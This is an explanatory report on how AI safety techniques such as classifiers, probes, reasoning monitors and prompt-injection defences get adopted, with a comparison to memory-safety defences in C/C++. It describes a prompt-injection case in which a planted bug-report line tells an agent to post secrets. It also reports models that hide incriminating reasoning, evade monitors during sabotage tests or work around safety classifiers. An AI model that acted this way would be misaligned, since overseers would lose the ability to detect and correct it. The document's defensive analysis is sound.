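# Why safety techniques from research fail to reach deployed AI systems

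## What adoption means and what decides it

An AI safety technique, or defence, is a method meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Researchers publish many of them, but only some become a routine part of the systems people use. In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes a filter against dangerous requests and replies. By May the company was running the filter on its new model, Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence for AI assistants, came out that spring. Simon Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) praised it as the first credible protection of its sort that did not just add more AI. A year later, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human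 Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) looked at 21 products and found that none offered CaMeL's kind of protection.

### Terms

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including answers, summaries and computer code. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that can also use tools (such as a web browser, an email account or a command line) and take many steps toward a goal with little supervision.

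The company that trains a model is its developer. An application builder makes a product on top of a model that someone else trained. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "developer" for both, adding "downstream" for the builder, but we use separate terms here because the two can do different things. A developer can retrain the model or inspect its internal workings. A builder who rents access to the model can usually control only its inputs, its outputs and the tools it can use.

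Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two common kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input designed to make a model break its own safety rules. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read while working for somebody else. In an example from Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a software project uses an agent to sort bug reports from the public. An attacker files an ordinary-looking report with a line at the bottom, disguised as a system message, instructing the agent to open a file of secrets and post the contents as a reply. The model receives the bug description and the planted instruction as one continuous string of text, and nothing in the syntax distinguishes them.

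A classifier is a model that labels a request or a reply as harmful or harmless, so that other software can block the harmful ones. A false positive occurs when the classifier labels something harmless as harmful. Anthropic calls false positives inevitable in any classifier system.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. It determines what a defence must achieve to succeed. The threat model for Claude Opus 4's filter covers people with basic technical training who want extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic therefore does not aim to stop someone from learning the chemical formula for sarin, which is easy to find, and leaves misuse unrelated to these weapons to other measures. A filter can work well against this threat model and still be useless to a bank worried about fraud.

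### Three stages

Bengio and colleagues define adoption as the point when people or organisations start using a technology. For a safety technique that is too early, because plenty of protections exist in products where hardly anyone turns them on. Adoption here means routine use in deployed systems, beyond a trial or a demonstration, and a technique passes through three stages on the way:

- Published. Researchers have described the technique and tested it, usually on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks).
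- Tried in a product. A company offers it as an experiment, a preview or an optional setting.
- On by default. People who use the product get the protection without doing anything.

FIDES, the defence in Microsoft's bug-report example, is at the middle stage. It labels each piece of content an agent reads as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and it blocks a tool when the labels break a rule. Microsoft released it in May 2026, marked it experimental and left it to application builders to switch on. Even when it is on, coverage can be partial, because any data source the builder forgets to label counts as trusted.

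The filter on Claude Opus 4 went straight to the last stage, with exemptions for customers Anthropic has vetted. That stage need not be permanent. Anthropic launched the filter as a precaution, before determining whether the model was dangerous enough to need it, and said it might remove the filter if the model turned out not to need it.

It is hard to tell which stage a technique has reached. Wang and colleagues count a product as using a defence if it ships at least one mechanism of that type, so optional settings count the same as defaults. They worked from public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, and they acknowledge that companies may have undisclosed mechanisms. They also count only mechanisms that involve a person in some way. For example, they leave out the data labels in the AI platform of Salesforce, the business software company, because users never see them.

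*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) points to a similar but more general bias. A researcher who breaks a commercial system has good reason to publish the attack, but the company has little reason to describe its fix in as much detail, so the public record probably understates how much defence is in use.

Products sometimes use research ideas in altered form. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a component of Google's browser that vets each action an agent proposes, and credits CaMeL as a partial inspiration. The component is an AI model making a judgement, so it lacks the strict rule-checking that made CaMeL attractive to security people. This may count as partly adopting the idea, but not as adopting the technique. The evidence shows that none of the 21 surveyed products offered CaMeL's type of defence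 in April 2026, but not that CaMeL had no influence on any product.

### Four older technologies

AI defences have a short history, and most of what people know about why good protections go unused comes from older parts of computing.

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a program must do and proving that it does. Tony Hoare published a logic for such proofs in 1969, but most software still ships without a proof.

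Static analysis tools search program code for faults without running it. Programmers at Bell Labs had one, called lint, in the 1970s. Many teams today have far better tools but ignore the warnings or never turn them on.

Memory safety is the guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory it should not touch. Attackers have long taken over machines by exploiting programs that make this error. Languages that provide the guarantee have existed for decades, but operating systems and browsers still contain millions of lines of C and C++, which lack it.

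Usable security is the study of why people do or do not use protections and how to design ones they will use. In the late 1990s, researchers in the field watched ordinary people fail to operate email encryption that was mathematically sound, and most email is still sent without that kind of protection.

These comparisons are fair because in each case the research was technically sound and uptake was still slow, so the delay must have come from costs, habits, incentives or design. But some AI defences may sit unused simply because they are not good enough yet, since an AI classifier works most of the time, whereas a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. The four cases were also chosen for their slow uptake, so they can show how adoption stalls but not how often it does.

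### Pressure and inconvenience

Buck Shlegeris, then chief technology officer of Redwood Research, an alignment lab in Berkeley, offered a simple model in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (2021). In the model, AI labs use sufficiently reliable alignment techniques, meaning methods for getting AI systems to act as people intend, if the pressure to do so is greater than the inconvenience. The pressure can come from a lab's leaders and employees, among others. Shlegeris compared it to whatever makes companies spend money on animal welfare or reducing environmental damage.

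The more interesting half is inconvenience, because Shlegeris meant something other than a worse product. Suppose a safe system required the lab to write its training code in Haskell, a programming language much less prone to bugs than Python, the usual choice. Machine learning is not fundamentally harder in Haskell. But all the libraries are in Python, so the switch would mean a great deal of annoying work, and Shlegeris expected that a lab would be extremely reluctant to do it. (Shlegeris called this a dumb example. It is close to what happened with memory-safe languages.)

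Other inconveniences on the list are organisational. A technique might need a more complicated process, or an independent team that attacks the company's own systems and whose findings managers take seriously. It might also need a lot of work with human labellers, which Shlegeris suspected machine-learning researchers avoid because they find it tedious.

In the model, a good technique can go unused because a lab doesn't care, because the lab cares somewhat but finds the technique too much trouble, or because the technique would make the lab's models uncompetitive, in which case even heavy pressure might not be enough. Shlegeris thought people could persuade nearly all existing labs to do fairly easy things, so plain indifference would have been surprising. The second case looked like the one where applied research could help, and in another answer from the same session Shlegeris described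 Redwood's applied work as an attempt to make techniques less burdensome to use.

All this comes from a forum answer about future AI that had no data behind it. The answer also groups quite different problems together as inconvenient. A slow filter, a difficult installation and a stream of wrongly blocked customers each need a different fix.

### The adoption condition

Splitting both sides of Shlegeris's comparison into parts gives a condition for adoption. A developer adopts a defence when

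*sB* + *P* > *R* + *I* + *F*

with every term in the same unit, say dollars a year.

- *B* is the harm that the defence avoids.
- *s* is the share of that harm, from 0 to 1, that the developer would itself bear through lawsuits, lost customers or repairs. The remainder is an externality: it falls on people who had no part in the decision.
- *P* is outside pressure, meaning what the developer would lose with regulators, courts, large customers or the press by going without the defence.
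- *R* is running cost: extra computation, delay and lost capability for as long as the defence is on.
- *I* is integration cost, the engineering work of fitting the defence into an existing system and keeping it there as the system changes.
- *F* is the cost of false alarms, including the customers who leave after the system refuses a legitimate request.

Leaders and employees who care about harm to strangers act as if *s* were higher than the company's accounts imply, so they have no separate term.

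The condition summarises an argument. Nobody has fitted it to data, and most of its terms would be hard to measure. Still, people who ship defences seem to reason in roughly these terms. The successor to Anthropic's first filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), had to meet strict limits on computation (*R*) and false positives (*F*) before its designers considered it fit for production. Zhang stresses *I*, arguing that showing a system can be attacked is often an academic problem, but making it robust can become an industrial one, involving hardware redesigns or tuning specific to each deployment.

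Microsoft's advice on when to use FIDES covers every term in the inequality except *s*. Microsoft recommends it for agents that read outside material and can also send email or spend money, where *B* is large, and for companies that need an audit trail for compliance, which is a form of *P*. It suggests doing without FIDES when the worst an agent can produce is a wrong answer, since *B* is then small, or when a builder is still prototyping and labelling would slow the work down (*I*). Each tool call requires some extra processing (*R*). Once a single untrusted item enters an agent's working material, FIDES treats everything afterwards as untrusted unless the builder removes the item, so it will sometimes stop a legitimate step (*F*).

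The size of *s* can decide whether a developer adopts a defence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defence would prevent $10 million of harm a year and cost the developer $3 million a year in total. If the developer would bear a tenth of the harm, *sB* is $1 million, so without outside pressure it declines, even though society as a whole would be $7 million a year better off with the defence. The developer would adopt it if declining carried a penalty worth more than $2 million a year, if liability rules raised *s* above 0.3, or if engineers cut the total cost below $1 million a year.

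A safety technique can even make a model more capable. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers they prefer. *The case for a negative alignment tax* says the method made models less toxic and also better at tasks and conversation, and that it was widely adopted because of those improvements. In the terms above, the lost capability inside *R* was negative, so a developer with no interest in safety would have wanted the method anyway. Its adoption is therefore weak evidence that developers will accept a defence that has drawbacks for them.

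Adoption also depends on who bears *I*. When a developer puts a filter around its own model, it does the work once, and every product built on that model can inherit the protection. FIDES instead requires each application builder to label its own data sources and tools, so many companies must repeat the same engineering work, and each weighs it against its own, smaller *B*.

Finally, *B* is the harm avoided in real use, which can be far less than a published test suggests. Attackers who know about a defence change their methods, and tired users approve whatever the system asks them to. If the $10 million defence stopped half as much harm in practice, *sB* would drop to $500,000 while the costs stayed the same. *P* might not change if the regulators or customers behind it check only that a defence is present. The condition can therefore hold for a defence that does almost nothing, provided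 it is cheap and an important regulator or customer wants it installed.

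## Which safety techniques deployed AI systems use

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues published the broadest public survey of AI safeguards. They found that almost all leading models had undergone adversarial training, in which a developer builds attacks on its own model, such as jailbreaks, and trains the model to handle them properly. They found little use in production of interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal computations mean, or of formal verification, which applies formal methods to the model itself.

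Bengio and colleagues also described monitoring and control tools as widely used. These include filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on hardware, user behaviour, a model's internal computation and its written reasoning. These tools are surely not all equally common, and the survey gives no count of the models that use any of them.

Eight months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), which mostly describes what the Forum's members do. They were already using human feedback and classifiers. The Forum described unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, as exploratory. Its account of adversarial training is probably compatible with that of Bengio and colleagues. Although the Forum listed the method under promising research directions, it also called it a baseline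 defence, and the research in question was about finding better attacks to train on.

### What changed in 2026

Filters are now standard at the large developers. Anthropic runs classifiers against chemical and biological misuse on all its recent frontier models. In June it added classifiers for several other areas, including cyberattacks, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the safety document published with the model. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) lists safety filters outside the model among the company's protections. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes an input filter that refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.

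Probes are the bigger change. A probe is a very small classifier that works on the internal state of the model it watches. As a language model processes a text, it produces a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe, a linear one, multiplies those numbers by a list of learned weights and averages the results over the text:

score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

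Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the activations for the *n* tokens and *w* is the list of weights. If the score passes a threshold, the system treats the request as harmful. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation.

Linear probes date from 2016. Ten years later, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google had put probes for detecting cyberattack misuse into user-facing versions of Gemini. Long inputs had been a particular obstacle because a short harmful passage in a very long prompt barely changes the average score across tokens, so the team designed probes that give more weight to the highest-scoring tokens. The new designs did little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

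In the same month, *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggested using a linear probe as the first stage of a filter. Five months later, Anthropic shipped that arrangement in Fable 5. A probe screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, which uses the probe's output to help decide whether to block the conversation. OpenAI added "activation classifiers" against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By September 2026, three of the largest developers were using probes in products.

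This doesn't quite overturn the finding about interpretability, because Bengio and colleagues put monitors of internal computation in a separate category. A probe detects a pattern that tends to accompany harmful requests, without explaining what the model is computing. Anthropic does use interpretability to explain what models compute, but mainly when testing them before release, for example to look for signs in the activations that a model has recognised that it is being tested.

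Reasoning monitors have also moved into products. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a monitor can check those steps for signs of trouble. The Frontier Model Forum still listed this as a research direction in June 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with monitoring on all external use in which the model calls tools, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A set of classifiers checks both reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. People using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review the action and continue. For programs that use the model through OpenAI's developer interface, the task stops without that option.

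OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, which leaves the monitors with less evidence. When testers instructed the model to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

Other developers' monitoring is harder to compare. In April, xAI listed real-time safety monitoring as something to explore. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models and reported in a later system card that this had caught rare cases of its Mythos 5.1 model working around safety classifiers. In the Fable 5 card, the company said it was much less able to monitor what its models do inside other organisations.

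### Agents

The best count for agents is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 prominent products as of the end of 2025. Nine had documented sandboxing, which isolates the agent to limit what it can reach. Eight limited the permissions of the agent's tools, and seven had defences against prompt injection. Nine products had no documented guardrails. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally offered guardrails as optional modules for the business to add.

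A defence against prompt injection can be a set of strict rules outside the model, as in CaMeL, or a model trained to ignore planted instructions. Most of the progress developers report comes from training the model. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The security firm Gray Swan then tested Astra on 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker allowed 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the previous model.

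### Inventory

The table below uses the three stages from the previous section: published, tried in a product, and on by default. Except for probes, the dates are approximate and mark the first well-known version for neural networks or language models. Several of the ideas had earlier versions.

Google used differentially private training for VaultGemma, a small open-weight model released in 2025. This technique adds carefully measured noise during training so that the finished model reveals very little about any single training example. Google also introduced text watermarking in the Gemini app in 2024. Watermarking shifts the model's word choices into a statistical pattern that software can detect.

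| Technique | What it does | First proposed | Status in late 2026 | Source for the status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | Steers the model toward answers people rate highly | 2017 | On by default at leading developers | Bengio and colleagues; Frontier Model Forum |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model to withstand attacks | 2013–14 | On by default on nearly all leading models | Bengio and colleagues; OpenAI |
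| Input and output classifiers | Block harmful requests and replies | No single origin | On by default at large developers | Anthropic; OpenAI; Google; xAI |
| Probes | Detect harmful use from the model's activations | 2016 | In products at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, chiefly against cyber misuse | Kramár and colleagues; Anthropic; OpenAI |
| Reasoning monitors | Check the chain of thought for signs of harmful action | About 2024 | On by default when GPT-6 Astra uses tools; unclear elsewhere | OpenAI |
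| Training-data filtering | Removes dangerous material before training | No single origin | Some filtering is routine; how much of it targets dangerous knowledge is unclear | Anthropic; OpenAI |
| Unlearning | Suppresses dangerous knowledge after training | 2015 | Published; no known default use | Frontier Model Forum; Bengio and colleagues |
| Differentially private training | Limits what the model reveals about any one training example | 2016 | Tried in a small model; no known use in a leading one | Google's release of VaultGemma |
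| Certified robustness | Proves that small changes to an input cannot change the output | 2017 | Published; proofs did not scale to large models as of February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues |
| Architectural defences against prompt injection | Limit by fixed rules what planted instructions can do | 2023 | Tried in a product (Microsoft's FIDES); CaMeL's type absent from 21 products surveyed in April 2026 | Microsoft; Wang and colleagues |
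| Text watermarking | Hides a detectable pattern in word choice | 2022–23 | Introduced in Gemini in 2024; apparently rare elsewhere | Google's announcement; Staufer and colleagues |

The evidence for the last row is indirect. Staufer and colleagues found that only three of the 30 agents supported watermarks on generated media, which also include images.

### How far to trust the record

Nearly everything in the status column comes from the developers' own statements. When a company names a technique and says which model it protects, the technique probably exists, since employees could easily expose a false statement. It is harder to tell how much of the model's traffic the technique covers. For example, Google's probes run in "user-facing instances" of Gemini, which could mean most of the traffic or a small part of it.

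Missing public information is much weaker evidence. The Agent Index has eight safety fields for each product, 240 in all. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them and marked these "None found", reserving "None" for confirmed absence. They gave every company four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. They also recorded only the agent's own features, not those of the underlying model. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a product with no documented guardrails may still get a good deal of protection from its model supplier.

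Some disclosures are too vague to show whether a company deliberately removed dangerous knowledge from its training data. Anthropic reports that it cleaned and filtered Fable 5's training data by methods "including deduplication and classification", which could mean removing duplicate web pages and spam, or removing papers on dangerous viruses. OpenAI mentions a filtering pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information, but doesn't say whether it also removes dangerous knowledge.

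Documents can also arrive late or go out of date. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reported that Google launched the model in March 2025 without a system card. For a while, outsiders had little basis for judging which safeguards it had. Even a detailed card published on time describes the system at launch, and developers keep adjusting filters after that. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced one such change two months after release.

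Companies sometimes have reasons to keep a safeguard secret, such as not wanting to help attackers. Outsiders know about one safeguard in Fable 5 only because Anthropic disclosed it. The first version of the system card described interventions that made Claude less effective for people trying to build competing frontier models. Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage the next day, under a headline warning that users would never know if Claude stopped helping them. A day later, Anthropic revised the card and changed the safeguard, which now switches such requests to an older model. Without the disclosure, users affected by the original safeguard could easily have thought the model was bad at the task.

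A technique that appears unused may be deployed without an announcement, built into a supplier's model, or described too generally to recognise. This is most plausible for data filtering, which leaves little visible trace in a product. It is less plausible for architectural defences, because application builders usually have to configure them and need documentation to do so.

### Hosted and open-weight models

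A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests to those servers, while an open-weight model's weights can be downloaded by anyone. Most of the table entries based on system cards describe hosted models, and many of the protections would be ineffective if anyone could download the weights.

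Anthropic sells the same weights under two names. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, and the relevant safeguards are lifted in Mythos 5, which is for a small number of vetted partners. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser-engine flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5 took full control of the target program in more than half of 41 cases. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same test. The protection is therefore mostly in the software around the model, and someone who stole the weights would have something close to Mythos 5.

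A developer that publishes a model's weights can still offer downloadable classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. Safety training is built into the published weights, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can rapidly reverse it. The developer cannot recall the copies or force users to install a fix.

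This makes filtering the training data more attractive for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because retraining a model to reveal information is harder if it never learned that information than if it was only trained not to mention it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material before training was ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, and a user can supply the missing information in a prompt. Some developers have started to use tamper-resistance methods anyway. OpenAI applied some of them to gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, and reported that versions it had deliberately retrained to be harmful stayed below its threshold for high capability.

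### What the adopted techniques have in common

Differences in how much compute the techniques need explain part of the table. Probes need very little, and they spread quickly once researchers had dealt with some of their practical problems. Differentially private training and certified robustness are about as old as probes, but almost no deployed systems use them, because at the scale of a leading model they need a lot of compute or are impossible. Compute can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI monitored all of Astra's outside tool use at what it called "significant compute cost".

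Commercial benefit helps explain that decision. Human-feedback training made models better products, as described in the previous section. Filters and monitors can help sales less directly, by allowing a company to sell a model it would otherwise hold back. Anthropic says the new classifiers allowed it to release Fable 5 for general use. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. The alternative to selling these models with a filter was selling them to hardly anyone, which makes even an expensive filter seem worthwhile.

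The table best fits the explanation that developers deploy the techniques that are easiest for them to add. Human-feedback and adversarial training extend a training process that the developer already runs. The developer can also add classifiers, probes and reasoning monitors around a finished model, and retune them, without anyone else's help. Architectural defences, which require work from each application builder, remain experimental.

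Unlearning and text watermarking fit this pattern less neatly. Developers could add unlearning to their training without involving anyone else, but the results are unreliable, and a small amount of retraining may restore what the method removed. Developers may be right to leave it out until it works better. Text watermarking is easy to add, and Google has shown that a large product can include it. But the people who benefit most are teachers, editors and others who want to know where a text came from, and they often aren't the ones paying for the model.

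## Running cost: how much slowdown or lost capability developers accept

The longest record of how much running cost (*R* in the adoption condition) developers will accept comes from C and C++. Researchers have measured the overhead of competing memory defences for decades, and it is public knowledge which ones shipped.

### Memory corruption and the 10% rule

Suppose a C program contains these two lines:

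```
char name[8];
bool is_admin = false;
```

Suppose a C program reserves eight bytes for a user's name in `name` and records in `is_admin` that the user is not an administrator. The compiler happens to put `is_admin` directly after `name`, and the program copies whatever the user types into `name`. C does not check the length, so if the user types nine characters, the ninth overwrites `is_admin`. Any value other than zero counts as true, so the user becomes an administrator.

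A spatial error occurs when a program reads or writes past the edge of a piece of memory. In a temporal error, the program keeps using a piece of memory after freeing it, when something else may be stored there. Full memory safety means stopping both.

*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) compared more than a dozen memory-corruption defences and examined why developers had ignored most of them. Techniques that slowed programs by more than roughly 10% tended not to gain wide adoption. Some people in industry wanted an average slowdown below 5%, and the rules of a Microsoft contest for new defences were consistent with that limit.

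| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomisation | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No |
| Address randomisation of the main program too, on 32-bit machines | 10% | 26% | No |
| Write Integrity Testing | 10% | 25% | No |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | 60% | 127% | No |
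| SoftBound | 67% | 150% | No |
| SoftBound with CETS | 116% | 300% | No |

The three defences that shipped make memory errors harder to exploit without preventing them. A stack canary is a random number that the compiler places between a function's local data and its return address, which is where the program resumes when the function ends. An overflow that reaches the return address overwrites the canary first, so the program can detect the change and stop. Non-executable memory prevents the processor from running anything stored in an area meant for data. Address randomisation puts code and data in unpredictable places, so an attacker doesn't know where to redirect the program. By 2013, attackers had ways around all three.

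SoftBound detects memory errors directly. It records the lower and upper limits of the memory that each pointer (a variable holding a memory address) may reach, and checks them every time the program uses the pointer. A formal proof shows that it catches every spatial error (an access outside those limits), provided that every part of the program has the protection. CETS adds protection against temporal errors, such as using memory after it has been freed. Developers chose defences that miss some errors but slow programs less over this more thorough protection.

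The table supports the idea that developers accept only a limited slowdown, but it doesn't establish the limit precisely. The most persuasive evidence is address randomisation, because the same technique can be compared at two levels of overhead. Most Linux distributions randomised the addresses of libraries, which caused almost no slowdown, but left the main program at a fixed address because moving it slowed it by about 10%. Szekeres and colleagues list no compatibility problem for Baggy Bounds Checking, so developers probably rejected it because of its slowdown. But every defence in use had an average overhead of about zero, so a limit of 3% would fit the table about as well as 10%.

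Low overhead did not guarantee adoption. Write Integrity Testing, which restricts the memory each instruction can write to, slowed programs by about as much as developers would accept. Szekeres and colleagues attribute its failure to problems with existing libraries. A shadow stack, which keeps a second copy of the return addresses, caused less slowdown but had problems with the way programs handle errors.

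The overheads are rough, since they come from the tools' own developers, who used different machines and test programs. Jung, Ritter and Hack (2024), in *Memory Safety Instrumentations in Practice*, put SoftBound and a competitor, Low-Fat Pointers, into one framework and measured slowdowns of 74% and 77%. Inserting the checks at a different point in compilation could make either tool look about 30% faster than the other. Even allowing for an error that large, SoftBound is too slow for developers to accept, because just tracking each pointer's limits, without checking anything, slowed programs by around 13%.

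In *Memory Safe C/C++*, the computer scientist John Regehr suspected that people were misjudging the tradeoff. He suggested that a slowdown might deter developers even when attacks do more harm, because the slowdown is immediate and the attacks come later. He proposed turning on the best available tool by default in a major operating system such as Ubuntu, since owners of fast personal computers would barely notice the slowdown. Szekeres replied in the comments that programs running two to four times slower was too much. Another commenter, who had worked on the problem for years, had heard people call any slowdown over 1% totally unacceptable.

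### How bounds checking became affordable

Hardware support can remove almost all of a defense's slowdown. The table shows no slowdown for non-executable memory because modern processors enforce it themselves. Researchers had earlier proposed scrambling a program's instructions to stop injected code, but that was much slower, and hardware support made it obsolete. Szekeres and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect more hardware features, but Intel later built shadow stacks into its processors.

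Google added bounds checks in software with little slowdown. C++ programs get many common data structures, such as resizable lists, from a standard library, and a "hardened" version of that library checks that each access stays inside the structure. According to *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024), Google turned these checks on by default across its servers, including those behind Search, Gmail and YouTube, and they slowed performance by an average of 0.30%. A very small number of components opted out.

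The overhead was much lower than the engineers had expected when, as Yasuda (2025) recalls in *Safety at Scale*, they thought bounds checking would slow production systems too much. They first tried it in late 2022, only in development builds, and then moved to tests, pre-production systems and a few live services, measuring as they went. Even a little extra overhead would have been noticed in these programs. Google's Chandler Carruth, posting as chandlerc, pointed out that a small number of heavily optimised services dominate the average, and that whole teams do nothing but remove inefficiencies from them.

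Several things had reduced the overhead. Compilers had become good at deleting redundant checks, such as a test at every step of a loop that already stops at the end of a list. Yasuda partly credits other languages with built-in bounds checks, which drove improvements in the compiler technology that Google's C++ code also uses. Google compiles its programs using records of how they run, which helps the compiler speed up the busiest parts. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes a collaboration with Apple on the library itself. Removing one unnecessary check reduced the overhead from 0.35% to 0.30%.

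The checks also had benefits that partly offset the slowdown but would not appear in a benchmark of it. They exposed more than 1,000 bugs, some of them over a decade old, and after the fixes Google's servers had 30% fewer crashes from invalid memory accesses. Google expects the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year.

The hardened library slows programs by 0.3%, compared with 67% for SoftBound, partly because it is better engineered and partly because it protects less. SoftBound checks every pointer, while the hardened library checks only accesses through its own data structures. Google's code declares around ten million pointers, and accesses through ordinary pointers can still go out of bounds. Google is gradually moving that code to structures the library can check.

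Preventing temporal errors still adds a lot of overhead. Yasuda estimates that doing so at runtime adds several times the overhead of bounds checking. Rebert (2026), in *Memory Safety at Scale*, quotes an estimate that Fil-C, a memory-safe version of C and C++, takes between one and four times as many processor cycles. Rust avoids most of this overhead by checking before the program runs, but existing code must be rewritten in it. Protections with less overhead are becoming standard. Dargo (2026), in *C++26*, reports that the new version of the language standardises library hardening, which all three major implementations already offered in incompatible forms.

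### Anthropic's filter

The cost of running Anthropic's filter fell similarly in about a year. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges that the added expense and refusals made that system less practical. The 2026 version it describes adds about 1% to the cost and refuses 0.05% of traffic.

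The filter originally had one classifier for the user's request and a smaller one that read the model's reply on its own. Anthropic first replaced them with a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the request, so it can catch replies that look harmless out of context. Using the larger classifier for replies as well increased the filter's compute use by half.

The next design was a cascade, where a small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. The small classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms only use some computation and the user never sees them.

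To see where the money goes, call the cost of running the large classifier on all traffic 1. The small classifier costs a third as much and sees all the traffic, so it contributes 0.33. It passes on about 10%, so the large classifier contributes 0.10. The total is 0.43, and the small classifier's share is

0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10) ≈ 77%

Most of the spending therefore went to the initial screening of conversations that were nearly all harmless, so making the large classifier cheaper would have saved little more.

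A linear probe can do that first check with almost no extra computation. In one comparison using Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

In the final system, the probe reads all traffic and passes 5.5% of it to the large classifier. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total on the same scale is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving that Anthropic reports. The probe and the large classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining their scores for the final decision also improves accuracy.

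| System | Cost, as a share of the old filter's | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the old filter's running cost, not the model's. If the old filter added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. The conversion is rough because Anthropic tested these systems on several different models, and a filter of a given size adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a larger model.

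Cascades and probes also account for only part of the improvement. The two-stage system's running cost was 5.4 times lower than the exchange classifier's, but an updated large classifier and a more efficient pipeline would have cut costs threefold by themselves. The old design's refusal rate was already down to 0.073% in the later comparison, far below the 0.38 percentage points in the original report. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage cascade did. Its 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial run in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and how many of those refusals would be mistakes depends on how rare dangerous requests are.

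Anthropic reduced the filter's overhead without weakening it. Human testers found serious failures about a quarter as often per attempt as they had with the old filter. In the hardened C++ library, by contrast, some of the saving came from protecting less.

Anthropic put the earlier kind of filter on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, months before the lower-overhead, probe-based system existed. That filter's overhead may have been lower than the 23.7% in the research paper, but it was probably well above 1%. A strict 10% limit might have ruled it out.

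Special hardware could eventually make the remaining classifiers faster too. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that their startup's chip, which nobody has manufactured yet, could run a small safety classifier in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than a current Nvidia processor.

### Private training

Differentially private training, which limits what a model reveals about any one training example, has not had a comparable breakthrough.

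In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of examples and works out a gradient for each: a list of numbers giving the change to the model's weights that would most improve its performance on that example. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the weights. Private training adds two steps. The first, clipping, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so that an unusual example cannot have an unusually large effect. The second adds random noise, scaled to the same limit, to hide whether a particular example was in the batch at all. For a batch of *m* examples,

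update = (clipped gradient 1 + … + clipped gradient *m* + noise) / *m*

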